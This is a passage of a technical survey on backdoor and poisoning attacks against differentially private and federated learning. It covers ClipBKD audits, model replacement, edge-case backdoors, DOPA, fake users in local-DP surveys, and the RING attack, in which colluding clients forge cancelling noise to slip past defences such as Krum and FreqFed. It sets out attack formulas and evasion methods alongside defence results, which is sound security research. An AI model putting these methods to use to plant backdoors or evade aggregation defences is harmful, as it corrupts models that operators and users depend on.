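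Some developers accept a large ε because they expect the real leakage to be much smaller. Feng and Tramèr conclude that this is unsafe unless the developers trust the pretrained model. The ClipBKD results also suggest this, since much of the apparent privacy on FashionMNIST came from random starting weights that the attacker did not control.

Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), uses poisoned pretrained models to make membership inference more precise. The attack works on image encoders and two kinds of language model. As a first precaution, the paper recommends that publishers release checksums so users can detect whether someone has altered and re-uploaded a model.

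### A detectable record is not yet a backdoor

None of these attacks breaks DP, because correctly implemented training keeps the true leakage within the proven limit. The audits show that leakage from one record can come close to that limit in the worst case. Modi and colleagues describe audits whose estimates come within about 30% of the proven ε under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. Ordinary records seem to leak far less, although an audit can only establish a lower bound and a better attack might find more leakage.

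This matters to a poisoner because the same ε limits both kinds of attack. For Gaussian noise with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 2, and under the group privacy cap a single record can raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to at most 37%. The audits suggest that this cap is realistic for some outcomes, but they don't show that a working backdoor is one of them.

An auditor only needs to detect some trace of the record, and can choose whichever is easiest to find. In *Adversary Instantiation*, the attacker marks parameters that have little effect on the model's performance. The mark may be easy to detect even though the model behaves as before. ClipBKD comes closer to a backdoor because it changes the model's response to the planted input, but its test does not require the model to mislabel that input.

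The principle behind ClipBKD could still help an attacker install a backdoor. If the trigger lay in a direction where clean data hardly vary, clean records would do little to counteract it, and its gradients would lose less to clipping than those of an attack that relies on gradient length. The ClipBKD experiments were run with at most eight copies of the poisoned record and did not report an attack success rate (ASR), so they don't show how many records such a backdoor would need.

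### Filtering out the planted records

Poisoned records designed to stand out may also be easy to remove. Modi and colleagues built a filter that, after every pass over the data, drops the five records in each class with the largest gradients, measured by each gradient's largest entry. Over 100 passes, this removed 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10. The measured ε for the ClipBKD image fell to 0 on both datasets. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 97.9% on MNIST and by less than 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

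The filter does not change the proven ε. Each record's score depends only on that record and the privately trained model, so if two datasets differ in one record before filtering, they still differ in at most one afterwards. A filter that compared records with the dataset's average would not have this property. Such filters, developed in data poisoning research, also tend to fail when less than about 1% of the data is poisoned.

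A measured value of 0 does not prove that the planted image has no influence. Modi and colleagues say that either the filter improves privacy or current audits miss something. They simulated the training and adjusted an image over 50 rounds to try to find a record that escapes the filter. The filter removed the best of these images after about 17 passes on average instead of 6. The adjusted image was also less detectable to begin with, at 1.96 compared with 2.45 for the original.

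The filter would probably be less effective against a large backdoor because it removes at most 500 records per class over the whole run. Razmi and colleagues' attack on 10% of a CIFAR-10 class used 500 patched images, so even if the filter removed only patched images, half of them would remain in training until the fiftieth pass. The gradients of planted records also shrink as the model learns the trigger, which would make the remaining images harder to detect.

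An attacker who submits gradients directly can get past the filter. In one test, Modi and colleagues inserted 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to escape removal. The audit measured a group ε of 27.26 for all the copies together, both with and without the filter.

In another test, the filter increased the measured group ε. The attacker inserted 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. Without the filter, the measured group ε was 4.43. With it, the trainer removed the larger gradients, so nothing cancelled the smaller ones, and the value rose to 27.26. The attacker must know the filter's settings. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the attack with planted records, because they could not control the length of a record's gradient throughout training. A trainer who computes every gradient from the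 data can rule out directly inserted gradients, but a server in federated learning cannot.

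## Malicious clients in federated learning with clipped and noised updates

A malicious client in federated learning can send any update, but the server can clip every update to a maximum norm and add noise to the sum. With enough noise, this gives client-level central DP.

### Replacing the model in one round

Suppose a server picks 24 clients in each round, all with the same number of records, and averages their updates. An attacker controlling one of these clients has trained a backdoored model θ* and wants it to replace the shared model θ. If they send the difference θ* − θ, the average contains only 1/24 of it, so they multiply it by 24 first. Averaging cancels this factor, and the new shared model is θ* plus whatever the other 23 clients contributed.

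This attack is called model replacement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a single malicious client in a single round can be enough. In general the attacker sends

n / (η · nₐ) · (θ* − θ),

where n is the number of records held by all the selected clients, nₐ is the number the attacker holds, and η is the server's step size. The attack works best late in training, when honest updates are small and hardly move the model away from θ*.

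Clipping removes the advantage of multiplying the update. If θ* − θ has length 4, multiplying it by 24 gives the attacker an update of length 96. A server with a clipping bound of 3 shortens this update to length 3, as it would the original difference. The shared model then moves 0.125 towards θ*, or about 3% of the way.

An attacker who takes part in every round can repeat this push, and would cover the whole distance in 32 rounds if no honest client pushed back. As with planted records in DP-SGD, the pushes add up while the noise partly cancels. With a noise multiplier of 2.5, the noise on each round's sum has a standard deviation of 7.5 in the attacker's direction, compared with a push of 3. After 300 rounds, the pushes total 900, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 130.

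Random selection helps the server more. If each client has a 1% chance of selection, one malicious client takes part in about three of the 300 rounds, and its total push of 9 is too small to distinguish from the noise. An attacker who controls 100 clients again averages one push per round.

### Norm bounds and weak DP

Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested two simple defences. The first, norm bounding, clips updates without adding noise. The second, which they called "weak DP", adds a little Gaussian noise after clipping. They assumed the attacker knows the clipping bound and stays within it.

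*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) describes one of these tests, which used the handwritten-character dataset EMNIST and 3,383 clients, of whom 30 took part in each round and one was malicious. A bound of 3 reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 89% to 5% without affecting accuracy. The server added no noise, so the reduction was not due to differential privacy.

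Weak DP does not give useful privacy either. Naseri and colleagues reproduced it with updates clipped at 5 and noise with σ = 0.025. Even if the server adds this noise to the average of 24 updates, one client can shift that average by up to 0.21, about eight times the standard deviation of the noise. An observer could often tell from a single round whether that client had taken part, and every further round would reveal more.

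### Rare inputs that honest clients seldom correct

A norm bound works partly because honest clients' updates reverse some of the attacker's changes to the model. If an attacker trains the model to label a 7 with a white pixel as a 0, the updates honest clients compute on their own 7s still move the model towards the correct label.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang et al., 2020) uses edge-case backdoors, which rely on natural inputs so rare that few honest clients have any. In one example, the attacker labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Honest clients' images of other planes do little to correct this label, so the backdoor lasts longer and the attacker can install it with a smaller update. The attacker can also keep their local model close to the shared one during training, so that clipping removes little or nothing from the update.

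Clipping and noise remain useful despite edge-case attacks. Xie, Li and colleagues, whose certificates appear below, cite Wang and colleagues both as evidence that clipping and noise can mitigate backdoors and as an example of an attack that can overcome defences that lack a proof of robustness. A successful edge-case attack also affects few inputs, so its effect on safety depends on whether those inputs matter.

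### Local and central DP against four backdoors

Naseri and colleagues wanted to know whether one method could protect both privacy and integrity. Their study is the main experimental case for DP as a defence against backdoors in federated learning. They used four tasks:

- On EMNIST, 2,400 clients hold 100 images of digits each. The attacker turns one corner pixel white and labels the image 0.
- On CIFAR-10, there are 100 clients. The attacker labels red cars as cats, without altering the images.
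- On Reddit comments, 51,548 users train a word-prediction model. The attacker chooses the last word of three sentences about London.
- On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, 660,120 accounts train a classifier. The attacker teaches it that tweets containing "I feel great" are negative.

The CIFAR-10 attack resembles an edge-case attack because Naseri and colleagues gave the attacker the images with red cars, so the honest clients had little data to counteract the false label.

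Training lasted 300 rounds, with one malicious client in every round. On EMNIST the server used 24 clients per round, so this attacker was about as strong as one who controls 100 of the 2,400 clients under random selection.

The central version protects all of a client's data. In the local version, each client trains with DP-SGD on its own records, which protects only one record at a time, so an ε of 3 is a much weaker guarantee there. The local results below assume that the malicious client adds its noise as the other clients do.

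| Defence on EMNIST | ε | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping at 5 | none | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | none | 7% | about 90% |
| Weak DP, clipping at 5 | very large | 16% | about 90% |
| Central DP, clipping at 5 | 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central DP, clipping at 3 | 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Local DP | 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local DP | 3 | 10% | 62% |

Central DP with ε = 3 and a clipping bound of 3 reduced the ASR from 88% to 6%. Clipping at the same bound without noise reduced it to 7%, and the model was 12 points more accurate. At ε = 8, where the bound was 5, the ASR was again almost the same as with clipping alone. Naseri and colleagues conclude that DP defends better than norm bounding, but they compare the 6% with the 37% that remained after clipping at the looser bound of 5.

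On this task, the noise seems to have reduced accuracy and added almost no protection against the backdoor. The weak DP result complicates this interpretation because weak DP did better than central DP with ε = 8, even though it had the same clipping bound and should have had much less noise. Each figure is an average of only five runs, which may explain part of the difference.

Local DP also reduced the ASR, but the model then misclassified 38% of ordinary digits. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 4% of digits would receive the attacker's label without any backdoor. Some of the remaining 10% may therefore come from ordinary errors.

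The results on the other three tasks are more favorable to DP. The table shows the ASR for each. Where Naseri and colleagues tried two privacy settings, it uses the stronger one.

| Task | No defence | Clipping only | Weak DP | Local DP | Central DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 26% | 14% | 10% (ε = 2.5) | 8% (ε = 2.8) |
| Reddit, first sentence | 83% | 62% | 57% | 45% (ε = 1.7) | 40% (ε = 1.2) |
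| Sentiment140 | 95% | 43% | 35% | 20% (ε = 1.9) | 15% (ε = 2.2) |

The ASR fell further under central DP than under clipping alone, from 26% to 8% on CIFAR-10 and from 62% to 40% on Reddit. On each dataset, both defenses used the same clipping bound, so noise is the likely reason for the difference. This is stronger evidence that noise helps than the EMNIST results provide. Oprea and Jagielski had said that their clipping-based account did not explain similar findings by Sun and colleagues.

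Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84% in the attacked model without a defence to 78% with central DP and 67% with local DP. On Reddit, where the task is next-word prediction, which is hard for any model, it fell from 19% to 16% with central DP and 15% with local DP. The drop was largest on Sentiment140, from about 80% to between 55% and 58%. Chance accuracy on this two-class task is 50%, so the defended models had learned little, which makes a low ASR less meaningful.

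Protection also weakened as the share of attackers grew. In a second EMNIST experiment, when ten of the 100 clients in each round were malicious, the backdoor worked on 67% of images without a defence and on 20% with central DP at ε = 3, while accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. On CIFAR-10, with ten malicious clients out of 100, the backdoor worked on 58% of images without a defence, 36% with local DP and 30% with central DP.

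The group-privacy guarantee cannot explain any of these results. For ten clients at ε = 3, the factor is e^30, or about ten trillion. The usual accounting assumes that the server selects every client at random, so it does not cover the attacker in the first EMNIST experiment, who was present in every round.

Noise has a clearer benefit for privacy than for stopping backdoors. Naseri and colleagues also tried to infer whether a given record was in the training data, a task on which random guessing is right 50% of the time. Against models trained on CIFAR-100, an actively malicious client was right 75% of the time without a defence, 74% with clipping and 71% with weak DP. Local DP reduced this to 55% and central DP to 52%. Operators who add noise for privacy also get some extra resistance to backdoors, but those concerned only with backdoors should first try a tighter clipping bound.

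### A certificate for one prediction

Naseri and colleagues tested particular attacks, and a better attack might have done more damage. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, prove limits on the damage that any attack by a given number of clients can do. In their setting, the malicious clients may alter their data and send any update, and an honest server clips the updates and adds noise.

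The first kind of certificate, certified prediction, says that the poisoned model gives a certain input the same label as the clean model. Because training is random, the certificate concerns the average over many training runs. Let F_A be the average confidence of the clean model in its preferred class A, and F_B its average confidence in the runner-up B. Under pure DP, each malicious client can divide F_A by at most e^ε and multiply F_B by at most e^ε. Class A therefore stays ahead of B after k malicious clients if

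F_A > e^(2kε) · F_B.

Including δ and solving for k gives the general result. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of malicious clients is below

K = 1/(2ε) · ln[(F_A · (e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B · (e^ε − 1) + δ)].

In one of their experiments, 200 clients train a model to tell the zeros in MNIST from the ones. With ε = 0.63 and δ = 0.0029, the model is right 97.4% of the time. Suppose its average confidence for some image is also 0.974 in the right label, and 0.026 in the wrong one. Since e^0.63 − 1 is about 0.877, the top of the fraction is 0.974 · 0.877 + 0.0029, or 0.857, and the bottom is 0.026 · 0.877 + 0.0029, or 0.0257. Their ratio is about 33, and dividing its logarithm, 3.5, by 2 · 0.63 gives K ≈ 2.8. Two malicious clients therefore cannot change the model's label for this image, whatever they send, but three might.

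Even a perfectly confident prediction would give only K ≈ 4.5 here, because δ keeps the denominator above zero. This agrees with the experiment, in which no image could tolerate more than about four malicious clients.

If an unusual image has confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, K is only 0.3, so the certificate does not cover even one malicious client. Edge-case backdoors target the inputs on which a clean model is likely to be least sure, so this certificate is least likely to help against them.

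### A certificate for the attacker's cost

The second kind, certified attack inefficacy, applies Ma and colleagues' theorem to malicious clients. It sets a minimum for the attacker's average cost, a measure that is high when the attack does badly. The formula is the same, except that k counts these clients instead of planted records.

If the cost is the share of inputs on which the attack fails, the largest possible cost, B, is 1. Suppose the clean model gives 97.4% of inputs a label other than the attacker's. With ε = 0.63 and two malicious clients, the attack must then fail on at least 27% of all inputs. The lower bound drops to about 4% with five malicious clients and to zero with ten.

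The two certificates change differently as privacy increases. The first two columns of the next table give the privacy budgets and clean accuracies that Xie and colleagues report for MNIST. The other columns give values calculated from their formulas, with clean accuracy as a proxy for both the confidence F_A and the attacker's clean cost.

| ε | Clean accuracy | K | Malicious clients tolerated | Minimum failure rate with two malicious clients |
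|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 72.8% | 1.7 | 1 | 41% |
| 0.42 | 89.2% | 2.5 | 2 | 38% |
| 0.63 | 97.4% | 2.8 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.87 | 98.9% | 2.5 | 2 | 17% |
| 1.85 | 99.6% | 1.5 | 1 | 2% |
| 6.93 | 99.7% | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |

A smaller ε means each malicious client can do less, which helps both certificates. It also requires more noise, which brings the confidence in class A closer to the confidence in class B. As ε falls from 6.93 to 0.63, the model loses very little accuracy, so K rises. Below 0.63, the gap between the two confidences shrinks so fast that K falls again.

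The limit on the attacker's cost does not need such a gap, because it only compares the cost after poisoning with the cost before it. A model that guessed at random would be very well protected in this sense, since no attacker could change its behaviour, but its predictions would not be worth certifying. Noise can also lower the clean cost, as it does in the table, but in all the experiments by Xie and colleagues the gain from a smaller ε outweighed this, so more privacy strengthened the certified attack inefficacy.

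### How far the certificates reach

Tolerating four malicious clients out of 200 is a useful result, but the setting was easy because the model only had to separate zeros from ones and training lasted three rounds. A privacy budget as small as 0.63 is much harder to keep over the 300 rounds that Naseri and colleagues used. At their ε of 3 and δ of 10⁻⁵, even a perfectly confident prediction could tolerate at most two malicious clients.

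On harder tasks, the ε that certifies robustness to the most attackers can give poor accuracy. For distinguishing aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, that ε was about 0.145, and the model was 64% accurate. For classifying the sentiment of tweets, it was about 0.224, and accuracy at nearly the same ε was 55%. When clients' data differed more from one another, the models were less confident and the certificates covered fewer attackers.

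Computing the certificates also uses up privacy budget. To estimate the average confidence, Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models, each of which uses the clients' data again, so a budget of ε = 0.63 per model adds up to 630. On CIFAR-10, they show a compromise that uses 70 models at ε ≈ 0.145, for a total of about 10. The certificates still cover about four malicious clients, but with a statistical confidence of only 80%. A developer who trains and releases one private model keeps the small ε but cannot tell from that model alone what the average prediction would be.

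Xie and colleagues also certify against individual planted records. In this setting, each client trains with DP-SGD on its own data, and the attacker may alter records but must follow the training procedure. On MNIST with ε around 0.4, the certificates covered up to about 12 planted records. At a similar ε for whole clients, they covered about five malicious clients, who by the paper's estimate could hold some 1,250 poisoned records in total. The client-level certificates cover more records because client-level privacy limits the combined influence of all of a client's data, but it usually lowers accuracy more than record-level privacy does.

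Actual attacks did far less damage than the certificates allow. The next table shows results on images of aeroplanes and birds, with private training at ε = 0.77. The attackers trained on images containing the trigger and multiplied their updates by 100.

| Malicious clients | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, private training | Certified accuracy, private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% | not applicable |
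| 2 | 65.7% | 88.1% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 87.8% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 54.7% | 87.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 87.0% | 0% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and whose labels are guaranteed not to change. With ten malicious clients it is zero, although private training reduced accuracy by only about one point. As with Ma and colleagues' bound for planted records, either much better attacks exist or the certificate greatly understates the model's robustness.

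The private predictions in this table are averaged over 100 models, which may itself have helped. The table gives accuracy rather than ASR, so it does not show directly how often the trigger worked. In a separate experiment that measured the attacker's cost, multiplying the malicious updates by 1, 50 or 100 made little difference to private models, as one would expect if clipping removes the advantage of model replacement.

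### One client with an optimised trigger

Recent attacks need fewer malicious clients. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one malicious client out of 100. The server picks ten clients at random in each round, so the malicious client takes part about five times during the 50-round attack. It does not know which defence the server uses.

The malicious client also optimises its trigger. It makes several copies of the shared model and trains each one briefly on different data and with a different step size, to imitate the variety among honest clients. It then adjusts the trigger until it works on all the copies. The table gives the average ASR on CIFAR-10 in the ten rounds after the attack, for this attack and two earlier ones. Neurotoxin changes parameters that honest training rarely updates, and A3FL also optimises its trigger.

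| Attack | Malicious clients | Plain averaging | Clipping at 1.0 | Clipping at 0.1 | "DP" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 23.7% | 97.5% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 79.4% | 100% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |

DOPA also reached 100% under the "DP" defence when the data differed greatly between clients, whereas A3FL with one client fell to 15%.

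That defence clips at 1.0 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015. One client among ten can shift the average update by up to 0.1, which is about 67 times the standard deviation of the noise if the server adds the noise to that average. The exact Gaussian conversion gives an ε of about 2,500 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a single round in which the client takes part. If the server adds the noise before averaging, ε is higher still. Even a modest noise multiplier of 1 would need about 67 times as much noise on the average.

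The result shows that one client can plant a backdoor despite clipping at 1.0 and very little noise. This matters to anyone who relies on weak DP, but it is not evidence about training with a meaningful ε. The almost identical figures for clipping at 1.0 also suggest that the noise had little effect.

This experiment could hardly have tested real privacy anyway. The model, ResNet18, has about 11 million parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each would have a total length of more than 300, while the average of ten clipped updates has a length of at most 1. A server can add that much noise and still train a useful model only if it averages many more clients per round, which shrinks the noise relative to what the clients' updates have in common.

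The result at the tightest clipping bound, 0.1, is the most surprising. Each appearance of the malicious client can move the shared model by about 0.01, so five appearances can move it by about 0.05. An ASR of 90.6% after such a small change suggests that the trigger would cause some misclassifications even without poisoning. An optimised pattern can make even a clean model misclassify an image, and DOPA optimises its trigger on close copies of the shared model. Qin and colleagues do not separate this effect from the effect of poisoning in their main results. The distinction matters because DP limits only what a malicious client adds through training.

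### Large and small deviations

Clipping shrinks updates that exceed a set norm, but it doesn't change small malicious updates that are repeated over time. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory from this kind of gap. It classifies backdoors by deviation, which is how far malicious updates are, on average, from honest ones.

Some defences screen for outliers or, like norm bounding, limit the influence of any one update. These work well against large deviations. With norm bounding, for example, an attacker gains nothing by making an update larger than the bound. However, updates that stay close to the honest ones still get through. Other defences try to remove the backdoor after the server has combined the updates, for instance by training the model a little further on clean data. These work well against small deviations, but removing a strongly planted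 backdoor may take so much retraining that the model loses what it learned from the clients.

Either type of defence therefore leaves a range of deviations that an attacker can use. To find this range, Fenaux and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defence and its settings and sees all the honest updates before sending their own. With 20 clients, their attacks broke 13 existing defences using at most four malicious clients, and sometimes only one.

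They then combined the two types of defense. The server first filters the updates or limits their influence, then trains the resulting model on a small clean dataset, clipping the gradients to keep this training stable. The clean set typically has 2,000 images, which is about 4% of the training data and fewer than the average client holds. The three best combinations withstood every attack tested, with up to eight malicious clients out of 20.

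This is a far larger share than Xie and colleagues' certificates can cover, but a new attack could still succeed, whereas a certificate holds against any attack as long as the number of malicious clients stays within its limit. The theory predicts that each defence fails beyond certain thresholds but gives no way to calculate them, and the idea that two defences can overlap enough to leave no gap is only a conjecture.

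A server could use both approaches by training a model privately and then retraining it on public images. The retraining would not weaken the differential privacy guarantee, which holds after any later processing that does not use the protected data again. Xie and colleagues point out that their certificates also remain valid when a server adds other defences in this way. The retraining might remove small backdoors that clipping and noise had let through.

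## Malicious clients that forge their own privacy noise

Local DP relies on participants to add the noise themselves. A private survey with one yes-or-no question shows what a dishonest participant gains by skipping this step.

With ε = 1, an honest participant reports the true answer with probability 73% and the opposite with probability 27%. About 27% of reports would therefore be "yes" if nobody had the trait in question, and about 73% if everybody had it. The server corrects for the noise by subtracting 27% from the share of "yes" reports and dividing the result by 46%, the difference between 73% and 27%. Each "yes" then adds 1.58 people to the estimated number with the trait, and each "no" subtracts 0.58. On average, an honest participant counts as one person if they have the trait and zero if they don't, while a participant who always reports "yes" counts as 1.58 people.

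A client that always reports "yes" counts as e^ε / (e^ε − 1) people in the server's estimate. At ε = 0.1, honest participants tell the truth only 52.5% of the time, so the server has to magnify a very small difference. This also magnifies the dishonest reports, so each one counts as 10.5 people.

Suppose the survey has 9,500 honest participants, 950 of whom have the trait, and 500 attackers who always report "yes". The server estimates that 17% of participants have the trait at ε = 1 and 62% at ε = 0.1. If the attackers had only lied about having the trait and then randomised their answers as instructed, the estimate would be 14.5% at either ε. A smaller ε gives the attackers more influence in this survey because the server corrects for noise that they never added, whereas under central DP it limits what malicious participants can do.

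### Fake users in larger surveys

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) studies this problem for surveys with many possible answers. Google has used such surveys to collect default homepages from Chrome users, and Apple has used them to find popular emojis. An attacker who wanted a phishing page to look like a popular homepage would need fake accounts. Cao and colleagues cite prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account, so 500 of them would have cost between $15 and $250.

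The magnification can grow with the number of possible answers. In the simplest protocol, a participant reports the true answer with a higher probability than each false one. With 100 possible answers and ε = 1, the probability is 2.7% for the true answer and 1% for each false one. The correction then makes one dishonest report count as about 59 people.

Another protocol has each participant send a separate noisy bit for every possible answer. A dishonest report for one answer counts as only 3.2 people at ε = 1, but a fake user can support several answers at once. If 5% of users are fake and all support the same ten answers, the combined estimated share of those answers rises by about 158 percentage points, which matches the gain Cao and colleagues report. They also prove that stronger privacy makes the attack more effective for the protocols they studied.

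Shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so the server can rescale its estimates, which reduced the gain from 1.58 to 0.46. Detecting fake users by recognisable patterns in their reports reduced it to almost zero. But neither measure is reliable. Against a third protocol, which compresses the answers before adding noise, the attack still gained 0.43 with both in place. In surveys that only ask for the most popular items, 5% fake users were enough to push ten randomly chosen items into the top 15.

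In *Fine-Grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Mean and Variance Estimation* (2023), Gong and others later extended the problem to numerical data with an attack on private estimates of means and variances.

### Adding the noise or skipping it

Gaussian noise averages out to zero, so a federated server can add up the updates it receives without magnifying them, and a client that skips the noise still counts only once. But local noise makes it harder for the server to limit the length of updates. If a model has a million parameters and each honest client adds noise with a standard deviation of C/50 to each parameter, an honest update is about 20C long. A norm bound that accepts such updates also lets an attacker push the model by up to 20C in one direction.

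Naseri and colleagues found that local DP reduced the success of backdoors, but the malicious clients in their tests added noise like everyone else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, tested malicious clients that forge their noise instead. They trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the Sentiment-140 tweet dataset, with 120 clients, 20% of them malicious. Thirty clients took part in each round, including six malicious ones in the main experiments.

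Each honest client trained on its own data using DP-SGD with a clipping bound of 10. The record-level privacy budget was ε = 5 for MNIST and the tweets and ε = 20 for the two CIFAR datasets. The CIFAR guarantee is very weak. The noise multiplier and number of steps given for CIFAR-10 imply a μ of about 3.3, which is above the level that Dong and colleagues consider non-private.

If the server doesn't defend against the attack, attackers get a stronger backdoor by skipping the noise. With two malicious clients among the 30, the attack success rate (ASR) on MNIST was 89% when they skipped the noise and 41% when they added it. With six, adding the noise barely reduced the ASR at ε = 5, where it was 97%, but lowered it from almost 100% to 77% at ε = 1. Local noise therefore gives some protection against attackers who add it as required.

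A server can also inspect the updates before combining them and discard those that look suspicious. Li and colleagues tested six defences that do this:

- Krum measures the distances between updates and prefers those that lie close to others.
- Flame and FreqFed group updates by direction.
- MESAS uses both distance and direction.
- DeepSight and FLShield examine how the updated models behave.

Some of these defences easily caught attackers who skipped the noise. On MNIST, DeepSight kept all the honest updates but only 4% of the malicious ones, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 11%. When the attackers added noise, DeepSight kept every update from both groups and the ASR was 96%.

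When attackers skipped the noise, Krum and FreqFed kept 98% of the malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones. A likely reason is that noise scattered the honest updates while the malicious ones lay close together, so the attackers looked like the most typical clients.

### Why noise hides the attackers

Malicious clients that teach a model the same backdoor compute similar gradients. Li and colleagues found that, without noise, two attackers' updates were close together and pointed in nearly the same direction, while an attacker's update and an honest one were further apart. Once every client added noise, these differences disappeared, and all pairs of updates were far apart and almost unrelated in direction.

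Suppose two attackers have identical gradients, and each adds independent noise 50 times as long as the gradient. The cosine similarity of their updates, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones, falls from 1 to about 0.0004. In a model with a million parameters, the similarity between unrelated noise vectors already varies by about 0.001, so the server cannot tell that the gradients match. It cannot tell from distance either, because the two updates are about 70.7 gradient lengths apart and would be almost exactly as far apart if their gradients pointed in opposite directions.

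The noise makes pairs of updates hard to compare, but their shared direction still accumulates over many clients and rounds. A backdoor can therefore build up in the combined model even though no single update looks unusual.

*Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (2025) gives a similar warning about systems in transport, energy and healthcare, and proposes an adaptive attack that hides in the legitimate noise.

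Adding noise does not always hide malicious updates. On MNIST at ε = 5, FreqFed kept 7% of updates from attackers who added noise, compared with 69% of honest updates, and the attack success rate was 12%. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to differences in the clients' data, which can leave malicious updates recognisable even after noise is added.

### Perturbations that sum to zero

Attackers can skip the privacy noise to keep their backdoor strong, or add it to disguise their updates better. Li and colleagues designed the RING attack to do both. The malicious clients coordinate their perturbations so that each one looks like privacy noise but together they sum to zero.

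If three colluding clients each want to move one parameter by 1 and add perturbations of +6, −9 and +3, the server receives 7, −8 and 4. These values look like noise around some unknown number, but they add up to 3, the same total as without the perturbations. The idea comes from secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when combined.

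Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Giraldo and colleagues (2020), who showed that an attacker can hide false data in privacy noise. But that attacker has to keep the false data small enough to pass for noise, which limits the damage. RING's perturbations can be as large as the honest noise because they disappear from the sum.

The colluders have to take part in the same round but do not need to know which defence the server uses. They clip their gradients as honest clients do, so RING does not exploit the loose limit on the length of updates. The record-level certificates of Xie and colleagues do not cover RING, because they apply only when malicious clients follow the training procedure.

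The next table gives the ASR on MNIST at ε = 5, with no defence besides the local noise.

| Malicious clients among 30 | Noise added | Noise skipped | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.9% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 96.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

RING was about as effective as skipping the noise. Cancellation alone probably does not explain the rise in ASR from 41% to 87%. When two of 30 clients cancel their noise, the other 28 still add theirs, so the variance of the total noise falls by only about 7%. Li and colleagues' formulas for the remaining noise cover only the malicious clients' share. Another likely reason is that clients train for several steps before sending an update. An attacker who adds noise at every step computes the next gradient from a model altered by that noise, so the backdoor may be weaker before the server combines the updates.

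### RING against six defences

Averaged over the four datasets and six defences, the attack success rate was 90.3% for RING, 57.5% for attackers who added noise and 51.9% for attackers who skipped it. The standard deviations were 14, 39 and 47 points respectively. The two simpler attacks nearly always worked against some defences and nearly always failed against others. The MNIST results at ε = 5 with six malicious clients are a clear example.

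| Defence | Noise added | Noise skipped | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | over 99.9% |
| Krum | 77.5% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Flame | 69.3% | 11.4% | over 99.9% |
| MESAS | 79.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| FreqFed | 12.1% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82.2% | 91.9% | over 99.9% |

Attackers who knew that the server used Krum could skip the noise. RING's advantage is that it worked against all six defences in this setting.

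Some defences helped the attackers. Krum kept 97% of RING's updates and 42% of the honest ones, which raised the malicious share of the combined updates from 20% to about 37%. This may be a side effect of making the perturbations add up to zero. With six colluders, each perturbation has about 17% less variance than real privacy noise, so a malicious update tends to be slightly closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to one another. A defence that selects updates with close neighbours would then select malicious ones more often.

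RING also worked with other backdoors, though not equally well. On MNIST at ε = 1 with no further defence, Neurotoxin, the attack on rarely updated parameters, had an ASR of 28% when the attackers added noise and 98% when they used RING. A distributed backdoor, in which different clients teach different pieces of the trigger, reached only 33% with RING.

The MNIST results are the most convincing because the models there were about 90% accurate. On Sentiment-140, accuracy was mostly between 55% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Attackers who added noise also had an ASR of over 99% without any defence, so privacy had given little protection for RING to remove. On CIFAR-10, the models were only about 27% accurate in a test with the main settings and no extra defence. Nobody would deploy such a model, so a high ASR there is weaker evidence of danger to a real system.

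### Where the attack fails

Two perturbations that add up to zero must be exact opposites, a pattern that stands out. On MNIST, with only two colluding clients, MESAS accepted 5% of the malicious updates and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 3.9%. Flame accepted 44%, and the ASR was 83%. With four colluding clients, the ASR under MESAS was back at 93%.

On Sentiment-140, two colluders had an ASR of 25% under Flame and 53% under MESAS. Flame also kept the two simpler attacks below 40% in this setting, so the mirror-image pattern may not be the main reason Flame succeeded.

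RING also needs honest clients to add enough noise to disguise its updates. When Li and colleagues weakened the privacy on MNIST from ε = 5 to ε = 10, which reduces that noise, Krum, Flame and FreqFed kept only 8% or 9% of RING's updates, and the ASR fell to between 11% and 14%. The attack probably failed almost completely in these cases, since each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images. Under the other three defences, the ASR remained above 99%. On Sentiment-140, no defence benefited at ε = 10.

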